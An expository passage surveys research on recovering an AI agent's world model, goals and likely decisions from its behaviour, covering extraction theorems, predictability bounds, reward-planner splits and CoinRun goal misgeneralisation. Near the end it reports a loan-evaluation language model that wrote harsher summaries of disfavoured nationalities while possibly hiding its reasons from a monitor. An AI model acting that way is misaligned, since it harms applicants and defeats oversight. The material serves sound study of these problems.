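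So the model's stated prior differed from the one behind its predictions. Capstick and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The stated prior may misrepresent what the model has learned, or the model may fail to use that knowledge when it predicts. They favour the second because the in-context priors mostly clustered around zero, as if the features were barely informative.

They also checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo updated its prior correctly. With example outcomes in the prompt, they again worked out the weights behind its predictions and compared them with a posterior computed from the in-context prior. This comparison makes sense only when the model behaves like a linear one, which it did reliably on two of five datasets. The two posteriors agreed on diabetes but not on heart disease. On diabetes, the prior the model reported was far from the one it used, yet it seems to have updated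 the one it used correctly. An observer who trusted the reported prior would therefore have predicted the model's answers badly, even though the model followed Bayes's rule.

The elicited priors were still useful when the researchers put them into a separate linear model and did the Bayesian calculation themselves. In a study of people living with dementia, they used in-home sensor data to detect urinary tract infections. With an elicited prior, their model needed about 15 labelled examples to reach the accuracy that a model with an uninformative prior reached 220 days later in the study. They could also change the prior by adding plain sentences to the prompt. When they added that previous infections, waking at night and frequent bathroom use all point to an infection, the priors on the weights for those three features shifted upwards.

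## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices between goals

The coin networks and language models of the last section output probabilities, but most agents output only actions. The two treatment policies at the start showed how little a record of actions can reveal. A bet with one prize and two ways to win it would have distinguished the policies, because the choice between the two ways depends only on which is more likely. Richens and colleagues build such bets out of goals. They prove that if an agent is good enough at pursuing these goals, anyone who can query it can compute the probabilities that govern its environment.

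The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks one of at least two actions. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, a robot that pushes a sticky door might get through with probability 0.3 and otherwise stay in the corridor. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of every transition probability.

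The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. An investigator can chain these goals so that the agent must complete them in order. The depth of the resulting goal, n, is the number of simple goals in the chain. The investigator can also join chains with "or", as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of an either-or goal is that of its longest chain.

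A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history so far and outputs an action. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

### Finding the switch

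To find the probability p that a push gets the robot through the door, the investigator sets a goal with two branches:

- turn left, then push the door N times, with at most k pushes succeeding;
- turn right, then push the door N times, with more than k pushes succeeding.

The robot's first turn doesn't affect the door, but it commits the robot to a branch. The investigator only needs to see that turn, so the robot never has to make the pushes.

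After each push the robot has to get back to the door. It can always do so eventually, because Richens and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other. It has no influence over whether a push succeeds. The best chance of completing either branch therefore depends only on p, and the number of successes follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in N flips of a biased coin. An optimal robot starts on the likelier branch. With N = 10 and p = 0.3, it behaves as follows:

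| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

The robot switches at k = 3, the median number of successes, so the estimate of p is 3/10. (The published algorithm subtracts 1/2 from k first, which matters little when N is large.) A switch at 3 shows only that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more pushes would narrow that range. The investigator then repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. She doesn't have to try every k, because with N = 100, halving the range of possible k values each time locates the switch in seven questions.

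### How large the error can be

An agent with δ above 0 may start on the less likely branch, but only if that branch is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. Its switch therefore falls near the median but not necessarily on it. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. The appendix derives it in the form √(p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))), where N is the number of trials (written n in the appendix). The two forms agree because N trials make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Each trial takes two links in the chain, one for returning to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome, and the opening turn adds one more. Depth 51 therefore means 25 trials and depth 201 means 100, which again give 0.1 and 0.05.

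Richens and colleagues also state that for small δ and large n, the error shrinks like δ/√n + 1/n. For an optimal agent, where δ = 0, this is 1/n, which shrinks much faster than the 1/√n in the main formula. Both are upper limits on the error, so they don't conflict. The main formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only a distribution's mean and variance and is therefore loose for a binomial distribution. The faster rate uses the fact that a binomial distribution with many trials is approximately normal.

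At 25 trials we can skip both approximations and calculate directly where the switch could fall. For p = 0.5, with k/N as the estimate:

| Failure rate δ | Error bound at depth 51 | Largest error actually possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, yet its choices still narrow p down. At depth 501, the bound on the error in the estimate of p falls to 0.1. Richens and colleagues stress that, for any δ below 1, a long enough horizon makes the recovered model as accurate as one likes.

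### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Each agent learned a model from this experience and then planned with it. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agents' choices.

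A simplified algorithm with weaker guarantees gives the agent a choice between N successes in a row and k failures in a row, and raises k until the choice flips. At that point p^N is roughly equal to (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability of success on each attempt. If p is 0.8 and N is 50, an agent that knows p switches at k = 7, and solving the equation with k = 6.5 gives an estimate of 0.81. For transitions with p below 1/2, the algorithm swaps success and failure.

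The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond 200 made almost no difference. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action allow about 100 tries of each, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by 0.032 on average. For 2,000 steps, the average error is 0.071. Both figures are close to the table's, so the algorithm seems to have recovered the agents' models almost perfectly, including their errors.

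The agents also did not meet the theorem's competence condition. At every depth and level of experience, they had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error still fell with depth at about the rate of the bound. Depth here means the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at 0.04.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the simplified algorithm uses goals on which a small error in the agent's estimate can lead it to choose a far less likely outcome. For example, an agent might estimate the probability of success, p, at 0.7 when it is really 0.8. If it has to bet on either 50 successes in a row or 14 failures in a row, it bets on the failures, which are actually about 87,000 times less likely. Its failure rate on that goal is practically 1, although its estimate is off by only 0.1, and the point at which it switches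 from one bet to the other still reveals its estimate of 0.7.

The experiment does not show whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one, because Richens and colleagues built a model into every agent. They point out that one can measure competence against the agent's own model instead of the real environment. The same algorithm then recovers that model, with the same bounds. This version comes closer to recovering an implicit prior, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts fairly consistently with it.

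### What an agent can succeed without knowing

The method fails for myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. To get through the door in one action, a robot needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic policy can't be used to bound any transition probability. In their proof, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

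The argument also holds without exact ties. Suppose the next state came from one fixed distribution 99% of the time, whatever the agent did, and from the action's real effects only 1% of the time. The best action for every immediate goal would stay the same, but the probabilities could be almost anything. The longer goals work because they compare p with a count, such as 3 successes in 10, and not just with the probability of the same outcome under another action.

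Rare transitions are hard to recover at any fixed depth. Suppose that one push in a thousand breaks the door. At depth 201, the error bound for an optimal agent is about 0.003, three times the probability being estimated. The most likely number of breakages in 100 pushes is zero, so the robot bets on "at most zero" straight away and the estimate is 0. The same happens for any probability below about 0.7%. To distinguish one in a thousand from zero, the investigator needs 693 pushes, which requires a goal of depth 1,387. An agent that is competent only at shorter goals may never have needed to learn that the door can break. The recovered model would therefore be little help to an investigator who cares about accidents.

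### What the theorem assumes

The agent must see the full state of the environment. The transition probabilities must not change, and no action may make any state permanently unreachable. A clinic violates this last condition because a patient's death cannot be reversed.

The investigator must also be able to set the agent's goals and test as many as she likes from the same starting point, which few deployed systems allow. Language models accept goals in words, but a goal like "at most 12 of the next 25 pushes" is unusual, and a wrong first move might reflect a misread goal as easily as a wrong probability estimate.

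Competence is also hard to verify. An investigator can count how often an agent achieves a goal, but δ compares that rate with the best possible one, which she generally can't compute without the probabilities she is trying to find. If she can't verify δ, she can still interpret the result as the agent's own model, provided the agent has one.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomises and that it observes its environment fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the error bound still shrinks like 1/√n, but it is looser, at about 0.07 instead of 0.05 for depth 201, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.

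His theorem also requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that randomises can meet the standard for δ = 1/2 without knowing p. An agent that picks its opening turn by flipping a fair coin, and then pursues that branch as well as possible, succeeds exactly half the time on every either-or goal about the door. Since no success rate exceeds 1, this is always at least half of the best achievable rate. The claim that even agents with a high failure rate must know their environment therefore holds only for agents that don't randomise.

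### Does the agent hold the model?

Richens and colleagues say their result shows that general agents contain world models, but add that they have proved only that the policy encodes one. They don't claim that the agent plans with this model, or draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

The weak reading is well supported. A network's activations determine its policy, so anything that can be computed from the policy must be present in the activations in some form. The competence condition also excludes the random policy that is a problem for theorems like Savage's.

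The stronger claim, that the agent stores probabilities and consults them, doesn't follow. A second robot could run on a lookup table with a separate entry for each goal. For ten pushes at the door, the table has eleven entries, one for each k from 0 to 10. Three of them are "right" and the rest are "left". An investigator would recover 0.3 from these entries just as she would from a robot that plans, but the table doesn't hold 0.3 as a number that any other calculation could use.

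The two robots differ in how they adapt when the door changes. If somebody oils the hinges and p rises to 0.6, the likelier branch of the ten-push goal changes for k = 3, 4 and 5. A planning robot that corrects one number will get all three right, along with any other goal involving the door. The other robot has to correct each of the three entries separately, as well as every entry for other goals that the oil has made wrong. Because both gave the same answers before the change, the algorithm cannot distinguish them, and the recovered model doesn't predict how either will adapt.

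No real network could be a pure lookup table. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network that handles most of them has to reuse something, and transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. I think this is a good reason to expect a very general agent to store a world model, but the argument relies on limited memory and doesn't follow from the theorem.

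### Changing the environment instead of the goal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem using the same switching trick, for an agent that makes a single decision with a known utility function. An experimenter alters the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or hiding an observation, and the agent responds to each alteration with a new policy. If these policies are optimal for all such alterations and all random mixtures of them, the experimenter can infer from them how the variables that affect utility cause one another, and with what probabilities.

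Levine's experiment with two treatments, described earlier, is the simplest case. More generally, the experimenter mixes a situation she understands with one she doesn't. Suppose she knows that action 1 is worse than action 2 by 4 units of utility when she fixes every relevant variable by hand. She applies an unfamiliar intervention with probability α and the familiar setting otherwise. As she raises α, the agent switches to action 1 at α = 0.8. The two actions have equal expected utility at that point, so 0.8 times action 1's advantage under the unfamiliar intervention equals 0.2 × 4, which makes the advantage 1 unit. With enough equations like this, she can recover the whole causal model.

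For slightly suboptimal agents, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. The theorem does not cover a few finely tuned environments. A variable that changes only the spread of outcomes, not their average, never affects the best decision, so it cannot be recovered from the agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

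The earlier theorem requires that the agent's decision not influence the variables that determine its utility, which rules out the multi-step tasks of the later theorem. But it recovers more about the environment, including which variables drive others. Suppose a barometer and the air pressure always change together. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which drives the other, but it needs to know once somebody moves the needle by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with altered environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

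Levine points out that the agent need not represent the extracted model internally, and the same is true for the later theorem. The proof assumes unlimited exact access to the policy. He lists as an open problem how many experiments it would take if each one returned only a single sampled action.

### An agent with a single reward

Most trained agents don't face a long list of goals or interventions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the counting goals unnatural because succeeding at them amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities. They instead ask how much an observer learns about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function that depends only on the state.

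Learning an agent's optimal policy gives an observer information about the environment equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment above, there are 5^20 policies that assign one action to each state, about 95 trillion. Harwood and colleagues begin with an observer who considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. They show that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of 5^20, which amounts to 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits.

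A policy of this kind can be written down in 46 bits, so it can't convey more than that. But the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy supplies only about one fortieth of a bit for each. Richens and colleagues can recover all of them because the agent makes another choice for every new goal it is given.

The result covers only optimal policies that neither randomise nor use memory. It also depends on the observer's prior. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any prior that stays the same when the labels of the actions are swapped, but an observer who already expects the brake to slow a car and the accelerator to speed it up doesn't have such a prior. She may then learn less than 46 bits from the policy, because she could have guessed part of it.

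## A medical AI whose next decision its past behaviour cannot settle

The extraction theorems assume an investigator who can query the agent at will, but most people who need to predict a system have only a record of what it did in one setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from such a record about the system's decisions in a different setting.

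The running example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The observer knows that it tries to maximise the share of patients who recover, so its costs are known, unlike in the treatment-threshold example. The AI has also tried both treatments often enough to learn exactly how well each one works. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose for these patients.

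### Two internal models that fit the same record

Suppose patients fall into five equally common cases, which differ in things nobody records, such as fitness and attitudes to health. Blood pressure is at level 1 in cases 1 and 4 and at level 0 in the rest. The second drug puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. In the table, 1 means the patient recovers and 0 means she doesn't. Models I and II are two internal models the AI might have.

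| Hidden case | Blood pressure in training | Training: treatment 0 | Training: treatment 1 | Drug, Model I: treatment 0 | Drug, Model I: treatment 1 | Drug, Model II: treatment 0 | Drug, Model II: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
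| Recovery rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two models share the training columns, so they match on everything the observer can record, which is only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. With treatment 1, for example, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1 and recover, 20% have it at level 0 and recover, and 40% have it at level 0 and don't recover.

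The drug changes nothing for cases 1 and 4, who were already at level 1. Cases 2, 3 and 5 move to a level they never had in training. For patients on the drug, treatment 1 is better under Model I, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under Model II, by 0.8 to 0.4. An AI would have behaved the same way throughout training with either model.

The training patients who were at level 1 without the drug don't settle the matter. Treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 only half, but they may have been at level 1 because they were fit, and fitness may also have helped them recover. A drug that moves an unfit patient to level 1 doesn't make her fit, so she may respond differently to the treatments.

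In the example, Model I also describes the patients correctly, but nothing in the training data favours it over Model II. A network's inductive bias determines which of the two it learns.

### Grounding, the preference gap and predictability

Bellot and colleagues represent an AI's internal model as a structural causal model, a set of functions that each compute one variable's value from other variables and hidden factors. They claim only that the AI's behaviour fits these functions, not that the AI stores them.

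An AI is grounded in an environment if, for every decision it could make, its internal model gives the recorded variables the same probabilities as the environment does. The medical AI is grounded in its training environment under either model. Grounding covers the effects of the AI's own decisions, but not the effects of someone else setting the patients' blood pressure.

The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second in the new setting, under the AI's internal model. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.6 under Model I and −0.4 under Model II.

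An AI is weakly predictable in a new setting if an observer can rule out at least one decision because no internal model that fits the record makes that decision the best one. It is strongly predictable if the same decision is best under all of those models. With two treatments, ruling one out leaves only the other, so the two definitions are equivalent. With three doses, an observer might rule out a lethal one without knowing which of the others the AI will choose, and that may be enough for safety.

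### How far the record narrows the gap

The observer can find the range of possible gaps without listing every model. Treatment 0 will certainly cure case 4 and fail in case 1, because the drug doesn't affect either case. The other three cases could all recover or all fail, so treatment 0's recovery rate on the drug is between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1 cures both case 1 and case 4, so its rate is between 0.4 and 1.

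The lowest possible gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, as in Model II. The lowest for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which occurs in another model, where treatment 1 cures cases 2, 3 and 5 and treatment 0 cures none of them. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest possible gap is above zero, and neither gap is. The observer has still learned something from the record, because without it either gap could be as low as −1.

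The first theorem that Bellot and colleagues prove extends this reasoning to an AI that also observes some context c about each case, such as a symptom. Someone then fixes a variable at the value z. For each decision d, three quantities come from the training record:

- s(d), the share of cases that had the value z anyway;
- k(d), the share that had both the value z and the context c;
- r(d), the average utility in cases with both, on a scale from 0 to 1.

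The AI is weakly predictable in context c if and only if there are two decisions, d and d\*, for which

r(d)k(d) / (k(d) + 1 − s(d)) − (r(d\*)k(d\*) + 1 − s(d\*)) / (k(d\*) + 1 − s(d\*)) > 0

The first fraction is the worst d could do, and the second is the best d\* could do. If d's worst beats d\*'s best, no model that fits the record makes d\* the best decision. The term 1 − s is the share of cases about which the record has no information, because they had some other value in training. Both fractions are calculated as if all these cases end up in context c, where they fail under d and succeed under d\*. If no pair of decisions satisfies the inequality, then for any two decisions there are models that fit the record and rank them in opposite ways. Strong predictability requires the inequality to hold between one decision and every other.

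Without context, k equals s and both denominators are 1. Treatment 1 then gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and treatment 0 gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8, the same figures as before.

The formula also shows why an AI is easier to predict when the new setting was common in training. Suppose level-1 patients still recover at 100% under treatment 1 and 50% under treatment 0, but now make up a larger share s of all patients. Treatment 1 then achieves a recovery rate of at least s, and treatment 0 at most 0.5s + 1 − s, so treatment 1 is certain to be better once s exceeds two thirds. If s is below one half, no record could rule out either treatment, even if treatment 1 cured every level-1 patient and treatment 0 cured none (assuming the treatments don't change blood pressure themselves).

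A rare context makes prediction harder again. Suppose 80% of training patients are at level 1, and 10% of all training patients are at level 1 and have swollen ankles. Among that 10%, treatment 1 cured every patient and treatment 0 cured none. The observer still can't rule out treatment 0 for patients with swollen ankles, because the drug might cause the symptom in the 20% who are not at level 1. Recovery rates for patients with swollen ankles could then be as low as 1/3 under treatment 1 and as high as 2/3 under treatment 0.

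### More data and other assumptions

Data from more environments may tighten the bound and cannot loosen it. Suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and salt intake, and 20% of the original patients happened to have the right values of both. If the AI has also learned from a trial in which doctors fixed everyone's salt intake at the right value, trial patients need to match only on blood pressure, and 40% of them may do so. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer may compute the bound for each combination of environments and keep the tightest one.

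Assumptions about causes help too. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, the inference from level-1 patients would be correct, and treatment 1 would lead by 0.5. Bellot and colleagues examine a weaker assumption, that a recorded variable with two values, such as whether a patient exercises, accounts for the connection. The recovery rates within each group then carry over to patients on the drug, which tightens the bounds because only the group sizes remain uncertain. But the AI's internal model must also satisfy the assumption, so somebody would have to convey it to the AI.

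Most other changes to the example widen the bounds:

| What the observer can assume | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real recoveries as recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
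| There is no drug, but 90% of the new patients are at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by sampling distributions at random. The exact values, found by moving a tenth of the probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment, are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. The fourth row comes from a formula that isn't tight, so an AI moved to a new population may be more predictable than these numbers suggest.

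The proxy in the third row matters for any trained network, because the observer usually knows the reward used in training but not what the policy ended up pursuing. If she can assume nothing about how the two relate, both bounds fall to −1. An AI that doesn't strictly maximise its expected utility is also harder to predict. If it ignores differences smaller than some λ, a treatment's lowest gap has to exceed λ before the observer can rule out the other treatment.

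The last row holds for any record. A model can specify that each patient who recovered on treatment 1 would not have recovered at the other blood pressure, and that the unknown change moves exactly those patients to that pressure. It can specify the opposite for treatment 0. So telling an AI that "conditions have changed" without saying how makes it completely unpredictable by this standard.

### Fairness and harm according to the AI's own model

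An observer may also want to know whether the AI's decisions are fair according to its own model. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual standard, under which a decision is fair to a person if the expected outcome would have been the same had she belonged to another group. Suppose 70% of the women in some category recover on a treatment. The AI's internal model might predict that none of these women would have recovered had they been men, or that all of them would have. The fairness gap can therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

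Data on actual men don't narrow this range, because the AI's model may include hidden differences between them and the women. The range has a width of 1 and includes 0, whatever the record. An observer can therefore never establish that a decision is unfair according to the AI's model, or that it is close to fair. She can still compare men's and women's recovery rates, but these only describe outcomes, not the AI's model.

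The result depends on the standard. Direct discrimination is the gap in expected outcomes when only the person's group changes. Past behaviour constrains that gap, though often not by much. With no data, the range of possible gaps has a width of 2. With data, the width is 2 minus the share of training cases that match the person in everything but group, so if 30% of cases match, it is 1.7.

Harm works in a similar way. A treatment harms a patient if she would have been better off with the alternative. Under both models in the table, treatment 1 harms patients in case 3, who would have recovered on treatment 0. But the record fits equally well with a model in which the two treatments cure the same third of level-0 patients, and in that model treatment 1 harms nobody. No patient receives both treatments, so we can't tell these models apart by observation. The AI's estimate of the share of patients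 harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, provided the treatments don't affect blood pressure.

### Splitting a policy into goals and rationality

These bounds allow for every internal model that fits the record, however contrived, so they describe the worst case. An observer with reason to think Model I much more likely than Model II could make a good guess about the treatment. Bellot and colleagues mention work by Yoshua Bengio and others that assigns each candidate model a probability given the data. This requires a prior over models, and the obvious choice is one that favours simple models.

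In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve a related problem. Their subject is how a machine could learn what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They assume an observer who has a complete description of the environment and of what the policy does in every state. She wants to split the policy into a reward function, which encodes the agent's goals, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases.

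A split into a planner and a reward function is compatible with the policy if the planner, given the reward function, outputs that policy. Every reward function has a compatible planner, because a planner can ignore its input and always output that policy. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function, and she has no further data to collect. Whatever an assistant does to serve the agent's goals, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

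One would expect a preference for simple explanations to remove the silly splits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Three of the silliest are among the simplest:

- the reward is always zero, and the planner outputs the policy regardless;
- the reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward;
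- the reward is −1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these silly splits needs only a few lines of code on top of a program for the policy. No compatible split can be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so the silly splits are within a few lines of the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function also gives a compatible split, and takes hardly any extra code. For example, if an AI competently chooses treatments to cure patients, its behaviour fits equally well with a wish to harm them and a planner that always picks the worst action for its goal.

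Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the split a sensible person would give for a human is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim about complexity is a conjecture.

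The conjecture faces a reasonable objection. If people act by applying a planner to a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may consist of those two parts. The true split would then be at least as simple as the silly ones, which have to contain the same program and add a few lines. I think this weakens the conjecture but has little effect on the result about mirror images. A few extra characters make the mirror image only modestly less probable, and how many it needs depends on the programming language.

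All compatible splits predict the same actions in every state, so someone who already knows a policy completely doesn't need a split to predict it. But a split can have other uses. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to a system in order to predict it, which the post *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts with attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them. A split also matters for predicting what the AI would do if its policy changed. If engineers gave the medical AI a better planner, it would cure more patients under one split and harm more under the mirror-image split.

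### Ways of narrowing the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which state what counts as a plausible goal or as approximately rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these, but people evidently share some, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Bellot and colleagues make a strong assumption of this kind, that the AI maximises expected utility and the observer knows the utility. This assumption removes the mirror images and leaves only the uncertainty about the AI's internal model.

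The assumption could be wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that people act rationally apart from random noise. But human errors are often systematic, and a method that assumes they are random will eventually infer that a person who keeps making the same mistake wanted the result.

Another way is to intervene more, by presenting the medical AI with simulated patients on the second drug and watching what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) recommends similar tests for language models. It describes a model that learned to evaluate loan applications from data biased in favour of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model began writing more critical summaries of applicants from disfavoured countries. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons from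 the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex of describing those applicants harshly. To tell which, one could change what the model is told about the monitor and see whether the summaries change.

Such tests can help us choose between internal models, but they aren't enough to choose between splits. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the policy responds to every possible test and still can't choose. Smith and colleagues think that, in the worst case, the facts about a language model's beliefs and goals may also be underdetermined.

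The remaining option is to look inside the AI. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls, and two different explanations fit that call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

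If Alice were a program, reading its code could settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" stands for that chance. A trained network has no named variables, so an observer who decodes a variable from its activations has to show that it plays the role the observer gives it. In the flight recommendation models described earlier, the beliefs that probes decoded did not reliably account for the models' choices.

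### Why extraction is still possible

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt helped prove both these limits and the extraction theorems of the last section. *General agents need world models* (2025), which they wrote with David Abel, contains the later of those theorems. The limits don't conflict with the theorems, because the observer sees different things in each.

That theorem recovers the probabilities of what follows from the agent's own actions, which for the medical AI are the two treatments. Extracting its world model perfectly would therefore yield the probability of each combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment, and these probabilities are the same in Models I and II. If the AI could prescribe the second drug itself, the drug's effects would follow from its own actions, and giving it the right goals would reveal what effects it expects the drug to have.

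The theorem also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because whether an agent succeeds at the investigator's goals doesn't depend on what it ultimately wants. The theorem recovers a world model but does not determine the agent's own goals.

Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem covers variables that somebody else fixes, but only for agents that act nearly optimally however those variables are fixed. An AI with Model II doesn't qualify because, although it performs as well as possible in training, it then gives patients on the second drug a treatment that cures 20% of them when the other would have cured 80%.

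## A game agent and an orbit predictor that generalised by rules nobody chose

The medical AI in the last section could have learned either of two internal models, and its training record would not have shown which. Researchers have trained real networks under the same ambiguity, then changed the setting to find out what the networks had learned.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and buzzsaws. The only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

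When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in each level, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Their experiments were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, their term for a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal its designers rewarded. An agent with a capability failure would die or get stuck instead.

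A character that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so the number of coins collected can be misleading. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that its standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The replication suggests that the 3.63-point difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In the original experiment, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the coin may have influenced the agent's behaviour somewhat.

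An agent following the rule "go right" and an agent looking for the end wall would both produce these results. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right.

The network had two outputs, an actor that chose the next move and a critic that predicted how much reward was still to come. Training uses the critic to evaluate the actor's moves, but the critic followed a different rule from the actor. Its estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. An observer who treated the critic as the agent's utility function would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

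Langosco and colleagues needed a prior even to call "go right" a goal. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a path, one in which an agent pursues some reward function and one in which a "device" maps inputs to moves without pursuing anything. The first explanation needs a prior over reward functions, and the second needs a prior over devices. They tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, with a uniform prior over goal squares. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, and a probability of 0.07 to paths from a policy that had memorised one route and wandered elsewhere. They concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define in environments much larger than this grid.

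### How much variety changes the outcome

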